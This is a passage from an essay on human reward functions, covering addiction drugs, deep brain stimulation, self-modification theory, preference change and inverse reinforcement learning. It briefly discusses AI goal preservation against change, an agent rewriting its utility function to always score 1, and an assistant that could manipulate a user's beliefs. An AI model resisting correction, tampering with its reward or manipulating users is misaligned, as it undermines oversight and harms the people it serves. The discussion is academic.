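Researchers became interested in semaglutide and related drugs after patients taking them for diabetes or obesity reported losing interest in drinking. In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025) gave 48 adults weekly injections of semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. They excluded anyone trying to cut down. Before treatment and near the end, each participant came to a laboratory that offered their favourite drink. Participants could earn money by delaying their first drink for up to 50 minutes, and then had two hours to drink as they liked.

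Some participants chose not to drink in the laboratory. Among the 25 with complete results, those on semaglutide drank considerably less. During the nine weeks, the semaglutide group also reported less craving and fewer drinks on days they drank. But they drank on as many days as the placebo group, and the difference in average drinks per day was not statistically significant.

Self-control is an unlikely explanation, since nobody was trying to drink less and the drug didn't affect how long people put off the first drink. Breath tests suggested that the semaglutide group slowed down earlier in the session, which Hendershot and colleagues think may reflect a feeling of fullness. If so, another drink became less rewarding, as water does for someone who is no longer thirsty. But according to the editorial *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking*, researchers still have to establish whether these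 drugs work by changing reward, by causing weight loss, by making people feel unwell, or by some mixture.

Larger doses seem to help people who do want to drink less. MIMS's *Semaglutide may be beneficial to individuals with alcohol use disorder, obesity* (2026) describes a trial in which 108 patients received semaglutide or a placebo for 26 weeks, and all were offered therapy. They had been drinking about 2,200 grams of alcohol in 30 days. Medical Dialogues' *GLP-1 may Lower Heavy Drinking Days in AUD with Obesity* reports that this fell to about 650 grams with semaglutide and 1,175 with the placebo by the end of the trial. The placebo group's drinking therefore fell about two thirds as much, perhaps because of therapy and their own determination. Hedrih's *Semaglutide might reduce how much people with alcohol use disorder drink* (2026) reports another trial of people who wanted treatment,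 in which the drug again reduced heavy drinking days but not how often people drank.

These changes may not outlast the treatment. In comments published by the Science Media Centre, one expert warned that the long-term benefits are uncertain once people stop taking semaglutide. If the drug makes alcohol less rewarding only while it is in the body, a few drinks after it wears off could teach the patient to expect as much from alcohol as before.

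### Gambling, and Johnny Cash

Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, and many patients take dopamine agonists, drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Some of these patients start to gamble compulsively. In 2010, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues reported that 5 per cent of 3,090 people with Parkinson's in the United States and Canada had a gambling problem. Others had lost control of their shopping, eating or sexual behaviour. Of the patients on agonists, 17 per cent had at least one of these problems, compared with 7 per cent of the rest.

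A survey like this can't show that the drugs are responsible, but the timing suggests they are. In 2005, Leann Dodd and colleagues described 11 patients who had become compulsive gamblers while taking agonists. Seven had begun within three months of starting the drug or raising the dose, and the other four stopped gambling after coming off it.

The drugs may have changed how these patients learned. In 2004, Michael Frank and colleagues found that people with Parkinson's learned better from good outcomes when they were on medication and from bad outcomes when they were off it. A loss normally makes dopamine dip, and a drug that keeps stimulating the receptors could hide the dip. Suppose a bet has a 40 per cent chance of winning 1 and otherwise loses 1, so that it loses 0.2 on average. If someone learns equally from wins and losses, they will come to value the bet at about −0.2. If they correct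 their estimate only half as far after a loss as after a win, they will come to value it at about +0.14 and keep betting, even though winning and losing are as rewarding as before. Agonists could also make winning more exciting or weaken self-control, and we can't tell from the gambling alone which of these happened.

*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes what looks more like a change in reward. The patient, Mr B., had suffered from obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years when surgeons implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a brain region central to reward. Within six months, his symptoms fell from extremely severe to mild. He had never been a great music lover, and for decades he had preferred the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and Dutch songs. Then he happened to hear "Ring of Fire" on the radio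 and found it deeply moving. He bought all of Johnny Cash's CDs and DVDs, and for years he listened to almost nothing else without tiring of it. But whenever the stimulators ran down, he ignored Johnny Cash and went back to his old favourites.

If the stimulation had only taught Mr B. to expect pleasure from these songs, he should have kept expecting it until he played one with the stimulator off and was disappointed. Instead, his old taste returned immediately, which suggests that the current had changed how rewarding the songs were. But this is a single case, and nobody tested it by switching the stimulator on and off without his knowledge. Mantione and colleagues considered whether Johnny Cash was a new obsession, but Mr B. enjoyed listening and felt no anxiety when he couldn't. They also suggested that the songs may have suited his new confidence, since he called himself "Mr. B. II" and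 felt like the hero of a film when he played them. If so, the current changed his taste in music by changing his mood.

Another patient with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder gave up smoking and lost weight after stimulation of the same region, according to the *Proceedings of the Fourth Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank*. It was unclear whether the stimulation caused either change, but the case encouraged researchers to try it as a treatment for addiction.

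### Would you take the pill?

Mr B. agreed to surgery to get rid of his obsessions, and becoming a Johnny Cash fan was an unintended effect. If someone knew exactly how a treatment would change what they care about, should they accept it?

A painter might have the reward function U1 = 2 × painting + wealth, and a pill could change it to U2 = painting + 2 × wealth. Without the pill, she would have 5 units of painting and 1 of wealth in her life. If she took it, she would work harder for money and have 1 unit of painting and 8 of wealth.

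| | Score by U1 | Score by U2 |
|---|---|---|
| Life without the pill | 11 | 7 |
| Life with the pill | 10 | 17 |

If she judges both lives by U1, the function she has now, she should refuse, because 10 is less than 11. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a sufficiently intelligent system would generally reason this way and protect its goals from change, since it is more likely to achieve them if its later self still pursues them.

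Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this argument into a theorem. Their agent has a utility function, which scores each outcome as a reward function does, and can replace it at any step. If the agent foresees how a change would affect its behaviour, and judges the whole future by its present function, it will never make a change that leads it to act worse by that function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved a similar result for an agent that modifies itself only when it expects to gain from doing so. Everitt and colleagues showed that this restriction isn't needed.

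Both conditions matter. An agent that doesn't foresee the effect of a change is indifferent to it and may damage itself by accident, like a Parkinson's patient who takes a drug for stiffness without knowing that it can lead to gambling. An agent that foresees the effect but judges each future moment by the function it will have then may change its goals on purpose. By that standard, the painter scores life without the pill at 11 using U1 and life with it at 17 using U2, and so takes the pill.

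### Why not make everything rewarding?

If she can choose any pill, then by this second standard, one that made every possible life worth 1,000 would beat both of her options, even if she never painted again or earned anything. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent using this standard can do no better than to give every outcome the highest possible score. With scores between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, doing so is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

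In one example, an agent is rewarded for winning at chess so that it learns to play. It finds a bug that lets it rewrite its utility function to return 1 whatever happens, and then it has no reason to play well. An agent that judged the change by its original utility function would not make it, because its later self would then win fewer games.

Part of the trouble is that the second standard compares scores from different functions. Doubling every number in U2 would not change how anyone with that function behaves, since the best action would stay the same, but it would raise the pill's score from 17 to 34. Unless something fixes a common scale for U1 and U2, such as how strongly the person feels each reward, the result depends on an arbitrary choice of units.

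A common scale wouldn't remove the whole problem. The painter wanted a standard for deciding how to live, and a function that rewards everything equally gives her no reason to do one thing rather than another. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters could accept this and say that a painter who enjoys staring at a wall as much as she ever enjoyed painting has lost nothing. Most people would probably think she was worse off without painting.

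Gershman's theory has a safeguard against making everything rewarding, because people would soon come to expect the reward and stop being pleasantly surprised. But the safeguard works only if pleasant surprise is still part of what they seek, and a pill could change that too.

Judging by the present function avoids this result, but people who always judged that way would have no reason to try to acquire new values. That seems too restrictive, since people go into therapy, convert to religions and take classes in music that bores them.

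### When changing a reward serves the values you already have

Some of these people are trying to achieve what they already want. The theorem assumes that the agent can do whatever it judges best. This is true of the painter, who could have earned 8 units of wealth without the pill but preferred to paint. But people addicted to alcohol often judge that they shouldn't drink and then drink anyway.

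This pattern can arise because people's preferences change as a reward gets closer. The psychiatrist George Ainslie argued that people discount delayed rewards steeply at first and then more gently. In a simple version, the value of a reward is its size divided by 1 plus the delay. Suppose a drink gives 5 this evening and −8 tomorrow morning, and each half-day counts as 1 unit of delay. This morning, drinking is worth 5/2 − 8/3, or about −0.17, so the person plans to stay sober. This evening it is worth 5 − 8/2 = 1, so they drink. This reversal can't happen with a constant discount factor, because each half-day that passes multiplies both values by the same number.

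If the same person takes disulfiram in the morning, a drink will almost immediately bring an extra penalty of, say, 6. Drinking will then be worth −5 that evening, so they will stay sober. They have changed the consequences of drinking to carry out the plan they had at breakfast. This resembles the near-sighted bird, which found more worms when its reward differed from its designer's goal.

In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes describes the conflict as one between the reward function and a learned value function, which assesses plans in advance. He gives the example of the many people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Their reward function would score the drug highly, but their value function scores it badly, and the value function determines what they do. He adds that when an alcoholic takes disulfiram, or someone with an opioid addiction takes naltrexone,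 they are essentially editing their reward function to agree with their value function.

Naltrexone can change what rewards a person, while disulfiram mostly changes the consequences of drinking. Avoiding a drug like heroin in the first place is the best everyday example of Omohundro's argument. Someone may expect to enjoy heroin very much and still refuse it because they would end up caring about it more than about their children.

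### Wanting to want something else

People also have desires about their own desires, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called second-order desires in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). He compared two addicts who crave the same drug equally. One hates the craving and wants to act on his desire to stay clean. The other is glad to be an addict and would try to bring the craving back if it faded. Frankfurt used the word "wanton" for a creature that has desires but doesn't care which of them it acts on, and in his view a wanton is not a person.

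The goal-preservation argument can fail when an agent has second-order desires. Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent's utility function scores what happens in the world and ignores any changes the agent makes to itself. Frankfurt's addicts don't fit that assumption. Suppose the painter also thinks she cares too little about providing for her family, and assigns a value of 2 to becoming someone who cares more about money. By her present standards, the life with the pill is now worth 10 + 2 = 12, so she should take it. She is still judging by her current utility function, but that function now also assigns value to which function she has.

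Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is just another desire, so it is unclear why it should have more authority than the craving. If it needs support from a third-order desire, that one will need support too. Frankfurt thought people could stop this regress by committing decisively to one of their desires. But a person can commit decisively to something foolish, and the willing addict seems to have done so.

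Byrnes's account of pride makes second-order desires look even more like ordinary ones. He proposes that people get a small reward whenever they imagine how they look to friends and idols, perhaps thousands of times a day. Someone whose friends like baggy jeans feels a little proud wearing them. A drinker's wish to be a non-drinker could start the same way, with the pleasure of imagining an admired friend's approval. This may explain where many second-order desires come from, but it doesn't settle whether to act on them, since the friend may be right that the drinker would be better off not drinking.

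### Learning to love music

Some people want to acquire a value they can't yet properly understand. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this "aspiration" in her 2018 book of that name. One of her main examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to appreciate classical music for its own sake. She can't fully say what is good about it, because if she could, she would already appreciate it. An easy credit or the hope of seeming cultured may help get her to class, but if those were her only reasons, she would be using music to serve values she already has. Callard says aspirants act on "proleptic" reasons, which anticipate a value they can only partly see so far.

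A reinforcement learning researcher might reply that the student is exploring. She has heard that classical music is rewarding but isn't sure, so she is trying it out, as Ana tried caring for people. That would explain why many people take such classes. But an explorer who was still bored at the end of the term would conclude that classical music isn't rewarding for her and lower her estimate, whereas an aspirant would think that she hadn't yet learned to hear what is good in it. Because the aspirant treats her own reward as a poor measure of the music, she needs another reason to think the music is good, such as the judgement of people who know it well.

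Mr B., by contrast, came to love an artist more intensely than most music students ever will, without working towards it or expecting it. Callard thinks the work matters because it is how people become responsible for who they are.

### Choosing for the person you will become

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people cannot make some choices in the usual way, by imagining each outcome, judging how good it would be and picking the better one. According to Paul, someone deciding whether to have a first child cannot know what having their own child will be like until it happens, and by then it may have changed what they care about. She compares the choice to an offer to become a vampire. All of your vampire friends say that they love it, but that may be because becoming vampires changed what they care about.

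People can ask parents what parenthood is like, or look up studies of how satisfied parents are. Paul answers that an average may not apply to the person choosing, and that it would be alienating to let statistics overrule your own perspective on such a personal matter. The testimony itself is also a problem because contented parents, like the vampires, judge their new life by the values it gave them, just as the 17 in the painter's table comes from U2. Paul suggests choosing instead by asking whether you want to discover what the new life is like and who you would become.

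Richard Pettigrew thinks that people can still choose by calculation. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he treats a person as a series of selves with different values, and proposes that they maximise a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves want. Suppose the painter considers only two selves and gives her present self a weight of w. The life without the pill is worth 11 to both, because she keeps U1. The life with it is worth

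10w + 17(1 − w) = 17 − 7w

which is more than 11 whenever w is less than 6/7. She should therefore refuse the pill only if her present self counts for at least six times as much as her future one.

This makes the disagreement more precise, but people still have to choose the weights, and Pettigrew allows them to choose different ones. His method also requires a common scale for the selves' scores. Without a limit on that scale, the method would still favor taking a pill that made everything worth 1,000 to the future self, unless that self had almost no weight.

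### Whose values count?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) examines the problem formally because AI assistants can change the preferences of the people they serve. In one example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. When she later tells it to forget that and order some, the assistant has to decide which request to follow.

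In Carroll and colleagues' model, events can change a person's reward function. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. The painter's situation is ambiguous because the life without the pill scores higher under U1 and the life with it scores higher under U2. Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which functions should count and found a serious flaw in each.

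One rule scores each moment by the reward function the person has at that moment. Carroll and colleagues test it on Bob, whose assistant can show him conspiracy theories. He would hate this at first, so the first step scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and every later step scores +100. The total is 0 after two steps and rises by 100 with each further step, so the rule favours converting him over any period longer than two steps. They also prove a general version for cases where one irreversible change is possible. If the new function would bring a higher average reward than any life without the change, the rule favours the change over a long enough period, however low the rewards are at first.

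Scoring everything by the person's first function protects Bob if he starts out as a sceptic, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one even if he later changes his mind. It can also make people miserable. Derek, adapted from an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. The rule pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he would later score each step at −10. Scoring everything by the last function is worse still for Bob, because it gives the assistant a reason to convert him even if it can take only one step.

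The most cautious rule allows a change only if every function the person might have scores the result at least as highly as making no change. The painter would have to refuse the pill, because U1 scores taking it at 10 and refusing it at 11. Almost anyone whose present and future values seriously conflict would also have to refuse such a change, and in Bob's case the rule permits only inaction.

These examples show that eight plausible rules fail, but they don't prove that every possible rule must. More generally, Carroll and colleagues note that a different story with the same numbers can make the assistant's influence look desirable. Suppose Bob is a child who hates his first piano lesson, at −100, and loves every lesson after that, at +100. Most people would call this good teaching. The reward functions are the same in both stories, so the difference must come from something other than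 the numbers, such as whether Bob is learning to hear something real or coming to believe something false.

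## Can a reward function be read off behaviour or the brain?

The stories about Bob and the painter included numbers for their rewards, but a real person's reward function has to be inferred from their behaviour, their brain or what they say. Some people's goals may not fit a reward function at all.

### When do preferences add up to one sum?

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis is true, meaning when someone's goals amount to maximising one expected sum of rewards. They consider preferences among histories, which are sequences of events and actions, and among gambles between histories. A reward function that looks only at the latest event and action can represent these preferences if, and only if, they meet five conditions:

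- **Completeness:** the person can compare any two histories, even if only to judge them equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate.
- **Continuity:** if a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.
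- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same event at the start of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that event.

The first four are the classic conditions for having a utility function, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. The fifth turns utility into a running total of rewards, but people's preferences can easily violate it. Someone who would rather eat Indian food than Italian tonight may prefer Italian if they had Indian yesterday. Adding the same event to both histories reverses the preference, which the fifth condition rules out because multiplying a positive difference by a number from 0 to 1 can't make it negative.

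Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already found tasks that no reward of this simple kind can express. In one, an agent on a grid must pick any of the four directions and always move that way. The agent's square contains no record of how the agent got there, so the reward can't depend on whether the agent has changed direction.

A person who likes variety has the same problem. Suppose Ana would be equally happy to build on weekdays and care for people at weekends, or the reverse, but would hate to do either all week. The first plan can be best only if caring at weekends is at least as rewarding as building at weekends, and the second only if building is at least as rewarding as caring. The two must therefore be equally rewarding at weekends and, by the same argument, on weekdays. But then building all week would be as good as either plan, which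 contradicts Ana's preference for variety.

Such cases aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no matching reward function. The remedy is to give the reward function more inputs. If one of them is what Ana did last, it can reward her for doing something different.

However, some reward function always fits a single fixed way of behaving. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) constructs one by assigning +1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and −1 to anything else. The same method would work for a sleepwalker, so we learn nothing about someone from the mere fact that a reward function fits their behaviour.

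### A daughter with a job

Conflict between desires does not by itself rule out a single reward function. Suppose a woman's father needs nursing and she also wants to keep her job. If she would give up an hour of work for some amount of extra comfort for him, a weighted sum of work and comfort can represent that trade.

Someone deciding whether to go on nursing her father may be unable to say which option matters more, without finding them equally good. A person who finds two jobs equally good will take whichever pays ten pounds more, but ten pounds is unlikely to settle this decision. If neither option is better and they aren't equal, her preferences violate completeness, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward function cannot encode such goals. Her eventual choice doesn't show that she managed to compare the options.

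She may also treat her father's safety as a limit instead of something to trade. Hamidi and Deacon argue that many biological drives work this way, because bodies die beyond certain limits. In an invented example, a job nearby earns 1 and puts her father at a risk of 1, while a distant job earns 4 at a risk of 2. Staying at home earns nothing and carries no risk. She wants to earn as much as possible while keeping the average risk to 1 or less, so she prefers the nearby job. If a coin toss decides each morning whether she works or stays at home, the nearby job earns 0.5 on average at an average risk of 0.5, and the distant job earns 2 at a risk of 1. The distant job is now within her limit, so she prefers it. This reversal breaks independence, so no single sum of rewards can represent her preferences.

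If she refused to accept any risk to him, however small, she would violate continuity instead, as would someone who gave their own death a reward of minus infinity. She may also want to be free to leave, even if she never does. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) covers goals like this, which depend on what an agent could do as well as what it does, and finds that simple rewards often can't express them.

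People also break these conditions by accident. Bowling and colleagues reply that goals are distinct from the behaviour used to pursue them, so muddled choices don't prove muddled goals. That is a reasonable defence of the hypothesis, but it makes the goals harder to find, because an observer sees only the choices.

### Working backwards from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). One intended use was to find out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising. The method has since become practical on a large scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills,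 safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

However, useful recommendations don't require the true reward function, and behaviour alone can't reveal it. A reward of 0 for everything fits any behaviour, because every possible life then has a total reward of 0 and nothing the person could have done would have been better. Ng and Russell dealt with this by choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. That is a sensible rule for choosing among the candidates, but it gives no evidence that the chosen function is the true one.

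Most researchers now assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones, but don't always choose the best. This rules out a reward of 0 everywhere, which would make people choose at random. It also lets an observer measure differences in value. In the usual formula, the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. The pianist who values practising at 2.7 and resting at 1 would practise about 85 per cent of the time. From that percentage, an observer could calculate that the values differ by ln(0.85/0.15), or about 1.7. But the observer still couldn't tell how much of the value of practising comes from the practice itself and how much from what follows.

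### Two pianists who make the same choices

In 1999, Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell showed how to change a reward function without changing which policy is best. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add to each reward

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ is the discount factor. Along a path through states 0, 1, 2 and so on, the discounted additions are

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + … = −Φ₀

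The γΦ₁ in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ₁ from the second, and later terms cancel in the same way. Discounting shrinks the last term towards zero. That leaves −Φ₀, which depends only on where the person started. Every path from the same starting point gains or loses the same amount, so the best path doesn't change.

Engineers use this "potential-based shaping" to give machines hints on the way to a distant goal, but it is a problem for anyone trying to understand a person. The pianist gets 0 for practising and 3 one step later, with a discount factor of 0.9. If the state of having practised has a potential of 2 and every other state has 0, the reward for practising becomes 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the later reward becomes 3 − 2 = 1. The total is 1.8 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.7, the same as before. A pianist who puts up with practising for the sake of the result therefore practises as often as one who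 enjoys practising and cares less about the result.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. If a person's choices are noisy in the way these models usually assume, an observer can assign any value to each state, and exactly one reward function will fit both those values and the behaviour. With 10 states and 3 actions in each, there are 30 rewards to find. Behaviour supplies only 20 independent numbers, because the three action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so 10 remain free.

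One reward function that always fits a person's behaviour sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often they choose it. Under this function, the person values the actions themselves and is indifferent to their consequences. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general settings and adds that behaviour also doesn't constrain the rewards in situations the person never reaches. For example, the behaviour of someone who has never had to nurse a parent doesn't show how rewarding they would find it.

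### What a change of circumstances reveals

The two pianists come apart when something changes. Suppose the recital is cancelled, so practising no longer leads to a later reward. The one who cared only about the result now gets 0 for practising and 1 for resting, so she rests. The one who enjoys practising still gets 1.8 and carries on. (This works only if the 1.8 is a reward for practising itself. If it came from reaching the next state, it could disappear along with the recital.)

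A change in patience can also distinguish the two pianists. With a discount factor of 0.3, the first rests, but the second keeps practising, which is still worth 1.8 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.1.

Cao and colleagues prove in general that if an observer knows how someone behaves under two discount factors, or in two environments that differ enough, only one reward function fits, apart from a constant added to every reward. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains when two environments don't differ enough. This happens when one set of potentials in the first environment and another set in the second turn the true reward function into the same false one, which then fits everything the observer has seen.

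The theorem assumes that the reward function is the same in both environments, which is easier to ensure for a program than for a person. Becoming a parent, for example, changes someone's circumstances and may also change their reward function. Comparing two people has the same problem, since their reward functions may differ.

Economists often use another method, in which they assume the reward for one action in every situation. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people reading serial fiction, who could stop after any episode. The researchers set the reward for stopping at 0, which let them work out the other rewards and estimate how readers weighed the cost of the next chapter against their hopes for the story. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumed reward is wrong, the other estimates will be wrong too, even when the model fits the behaviour perfectly. A reward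 of 0 is probably wrong for leaving a sick father, though it may well be about right for closing a novel.

Observers also have to know what people believe. Rawat and Rust mention a 2025 study of serves in professional tennis. Servers presumably want to win, so the researchers took the reward as known and worked out what the players believed about their chances with each kind of serve. Outside sport, both rewards and beliefs are usually unknown. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, points out that if a model leaves out part of someone's situation, the estimated reward can reflect their beliefs and constraints as well as what they want. For example, commuters who take the bus because they have no car may appear to prefer buses.

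Inferring rewards is no easier when people respond to one another, as in a family. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) finds that watching one fixed pair of strategies is often not enough to identify the exact reward. The paper's goal is instead to find a reward function that would lead to nearly the same responses.

### When people make mistakes

All of these results assume that people pursue their rewards well, or at least that their errors are random. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person as a reward function plus a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer has to work out both at once.

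Perhaps Zaremba's doughnut eater wants to gain muscle and has a weak planner. But his behaviour also fits three absurd descriptions:

- He gets a reward for whatever he does, and always goes for the biggest immediate reward.
- He gets a penalty for whatever he does, and always goes for the biggest immediate penalty.
- Nothing rewards him, and his planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward function is.

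Scientists usually deal with absurd theories by preferring simpler ones, but that doesn't rule out the absurd descriptions here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any description that fits the man's behaviour can be used to generate it, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The absurd descriptions are only slightly longer than that minimum, because "reward whatever he does" takes just a few extra instructions. A sensible description is long because it also has to specify which of his actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. That includes details like those from one experiment, in which thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for things, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate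 than for wine.

We can't even distinguish a reward function from its opposite by choosing the simpler description of someone's behaviour. If a man wants muscle and plans fairly well, we can describe his behaviour just as simply by saying that he wants to avoid muscle and plans badly to the same degree.

Watching him in more environments wouldn't help, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows what he would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd descriptions are simple, given a reasonable programming language, but their argument has a gap because they offer only informal reasons for thinking that every sensible description is more complex.

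People often agree about when someone else has made a mistake. If a man runs for a train, misses it and swears, nobody concludes that he wanted to miss it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this agreement that people share assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong, and that people can't have learned these assumptions from observation alone. Researchers who estimate biases from behaviour make similar assumptions, for example that people discount the future in a particular way. Their estimates can be good only if those assumptions are accurate.

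### Love, or what people will say

Suppose the daughter gives up her job and nurses her father for years. She may do it because she loves him, or because she is afraid of what people will say if she doesn't. Either way, she cooks the same meals and gets up just as often in the night. The two lives seem to differ in meaning, but someone who watched only what she did each day couldn't tell them apart.

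Some changes of circumstances would help:

| What changes | If she acts from love | If she fears gossip |
|---|---|---|
| A home opens where he would be happier, but the neighbours would disapprove | She moves him there | She keeps him with her |
| They move to a town where nobody knows them | She nurses him as before | She does less |
| A nurse takes over, and everyone says she has done enough | She still sits with him | She stays away |

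If imagined approval is itself a reward, as Byrnes proposes in *Reward Function Design*, a daughter who cares about her old neighbours' opinion might go on nursing her father in a new town hundreds of miles away because she can still imagine their approval. This makes the new town a weaker test than the new home, which sets her father's happiness against the neighbours' approval.

Most daughters in her position probably have both motives, and choices can then show the balance between them. Write her reward as

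a × his comfort + b × other people's good opinion

Suppose the home would raise his comfort by 3 and lower people's opinion of her by 2. If she moves him, 3a is more than 2b, so a is more than two thirds of b. If she would refuse a home that raised his comfort by only 1 and still lowered people's opinion of her by 2, a is less than twice b. More choices of this kind would narrow the range.

But each inference depends on her beliefs. If she refuses because she thinks he would be lonely in the home, she may be acting out of love. She may also love him and make a bad decision, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

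Cao and colleagues' theorem also leaves undetermined the constant that can be added to every reward. Suppose each day of nursing him gives her a reward of 2 and each day away gives 0. If nursing gave 0 and a day away gave −2, the difference would still be 2, so she would make the same choices. Yet her life would be full of reward in the first case and would consist of avoiding punishment in the second. Choices about how long something lasts can sometimes reveal the constant, but only if the observer knows how rewarding the alternative is.

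### Looking inside the brain

In their argument, Armstrong and Mindermann treat a person as a list of situations and responses. Quite different mechanisms can produce the same list, and a brain that ignores its reward signal is physically different from one that learns from it. Examining the mechanism might therefore identify a person's reward function even though behaviour alone can't.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) suggests inferring the brain's reward functions as one way to use neuroscience to make AI safer. The method would combine inverse reinforcement learning with comparisons between species and between brains and artificial networks. The paper says many of the proposals it reviews are still embryonic.

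One approach would infer reward from prediction errors, which many dopamine neurons seem to signal. Given a prediction error δ and the person's value estimates V, the reward could be calculated as R = δ + V(current state) − γV(next state). But δ alone leaves the earlier ambiguity unresolved. Adding γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to every reward and subtracting Φ from every value estimate does not change δ, because the added terms cancel. The pianist who enjoys practising and the one who wants the result could therefore have identical prediction errors. Once both have learned what to expect, their errors are close to 0.

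Researchers can get round this by using an event that the animal didn't expect and that leads to nothing else. Both value estimates are then about 0, so the error is roughly the reward. In 2014, William Stauffer, Armin Lak and Wolfram Schultz used monkeys' choices between gambles to measure how much they valued different amounts of juice. When the monkeys then got juice unexpectedly, their dopamine neurons' responses followed the measured values. This is good evidence that dopamine can reveal how rewarding a drink is. A daughter's years with her father are full of expectations, so this method would be very hard to use on her. Dopamine also may not carry a single number. Hamidi and Deacon cite evidence that individual dopamine neurons signal errors about different features of an event.

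The other approach is to map the brain's wiring. If Byrnes is right that the innate part of human reward lies mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, a sufficiently detailed map of those regions might show what triggers it. In 2024, researchers published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. Even with a complete map, researchers would still need to know what each cell responds to and how strongly it affects the others. And on Byrnes's account, learned predictors also feed into reward, so a map of the innate circuits wouldn't show whose opinion the daughter fears.

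### Asking the person

It is much easier to ask people what they feel. A woman can say whether she feels tenderness or dread when her father calls, and a pianist can say whether she enjoys practising, which their choices alone couldn't show. A question can also replace an experiment that nobody could carry out. Asking "Would you still do it if nobody ever knew?" takes a few seconds, while moving to another town to find out would take months.

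People are less reliable when they explain why they do things. In a study Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the one on the far right. They said it was better made, and almost all denied that its position could have made a difference. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most of the time people didn't notice, and many explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected.

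People's reports about their own values can be unstable too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their values differently depending on the order of the questions. Byrnes adds that the reward from imagined approval can be so slight that people don't notice it. If the daughter is afraid of what people will say, she also has a strong reason to tell them, and herself, that she does it for love. Her answer to a general question about her motives is therefore weak evidence. Her feelings at particular moments may be better evidence, for example if she notices that she is disappointed when her father has a good day and nobody is there to see it.

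## Does getting what is rewarding make people satisfied with their lives?

Zaremba said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people get satisfaction with life from optimising their reward functions. If "satisfaction" just means a large total of reward, this is true by definition. Testing the claim requires measuring satisfaction separately from reward, so researchers ask people how they feel. *An Adaptive Motivation Approach to Understanding the 'How' and 'Why' of Wellbeing* (Rusk, 2022) distinguishes experiential wellbeing, which is roughly how happy people feel at the moment, from reflective wellbeing, which is roughly how satisfied they are when they think about their lives. Reward could affect one without affecting the other.

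### Better than expected

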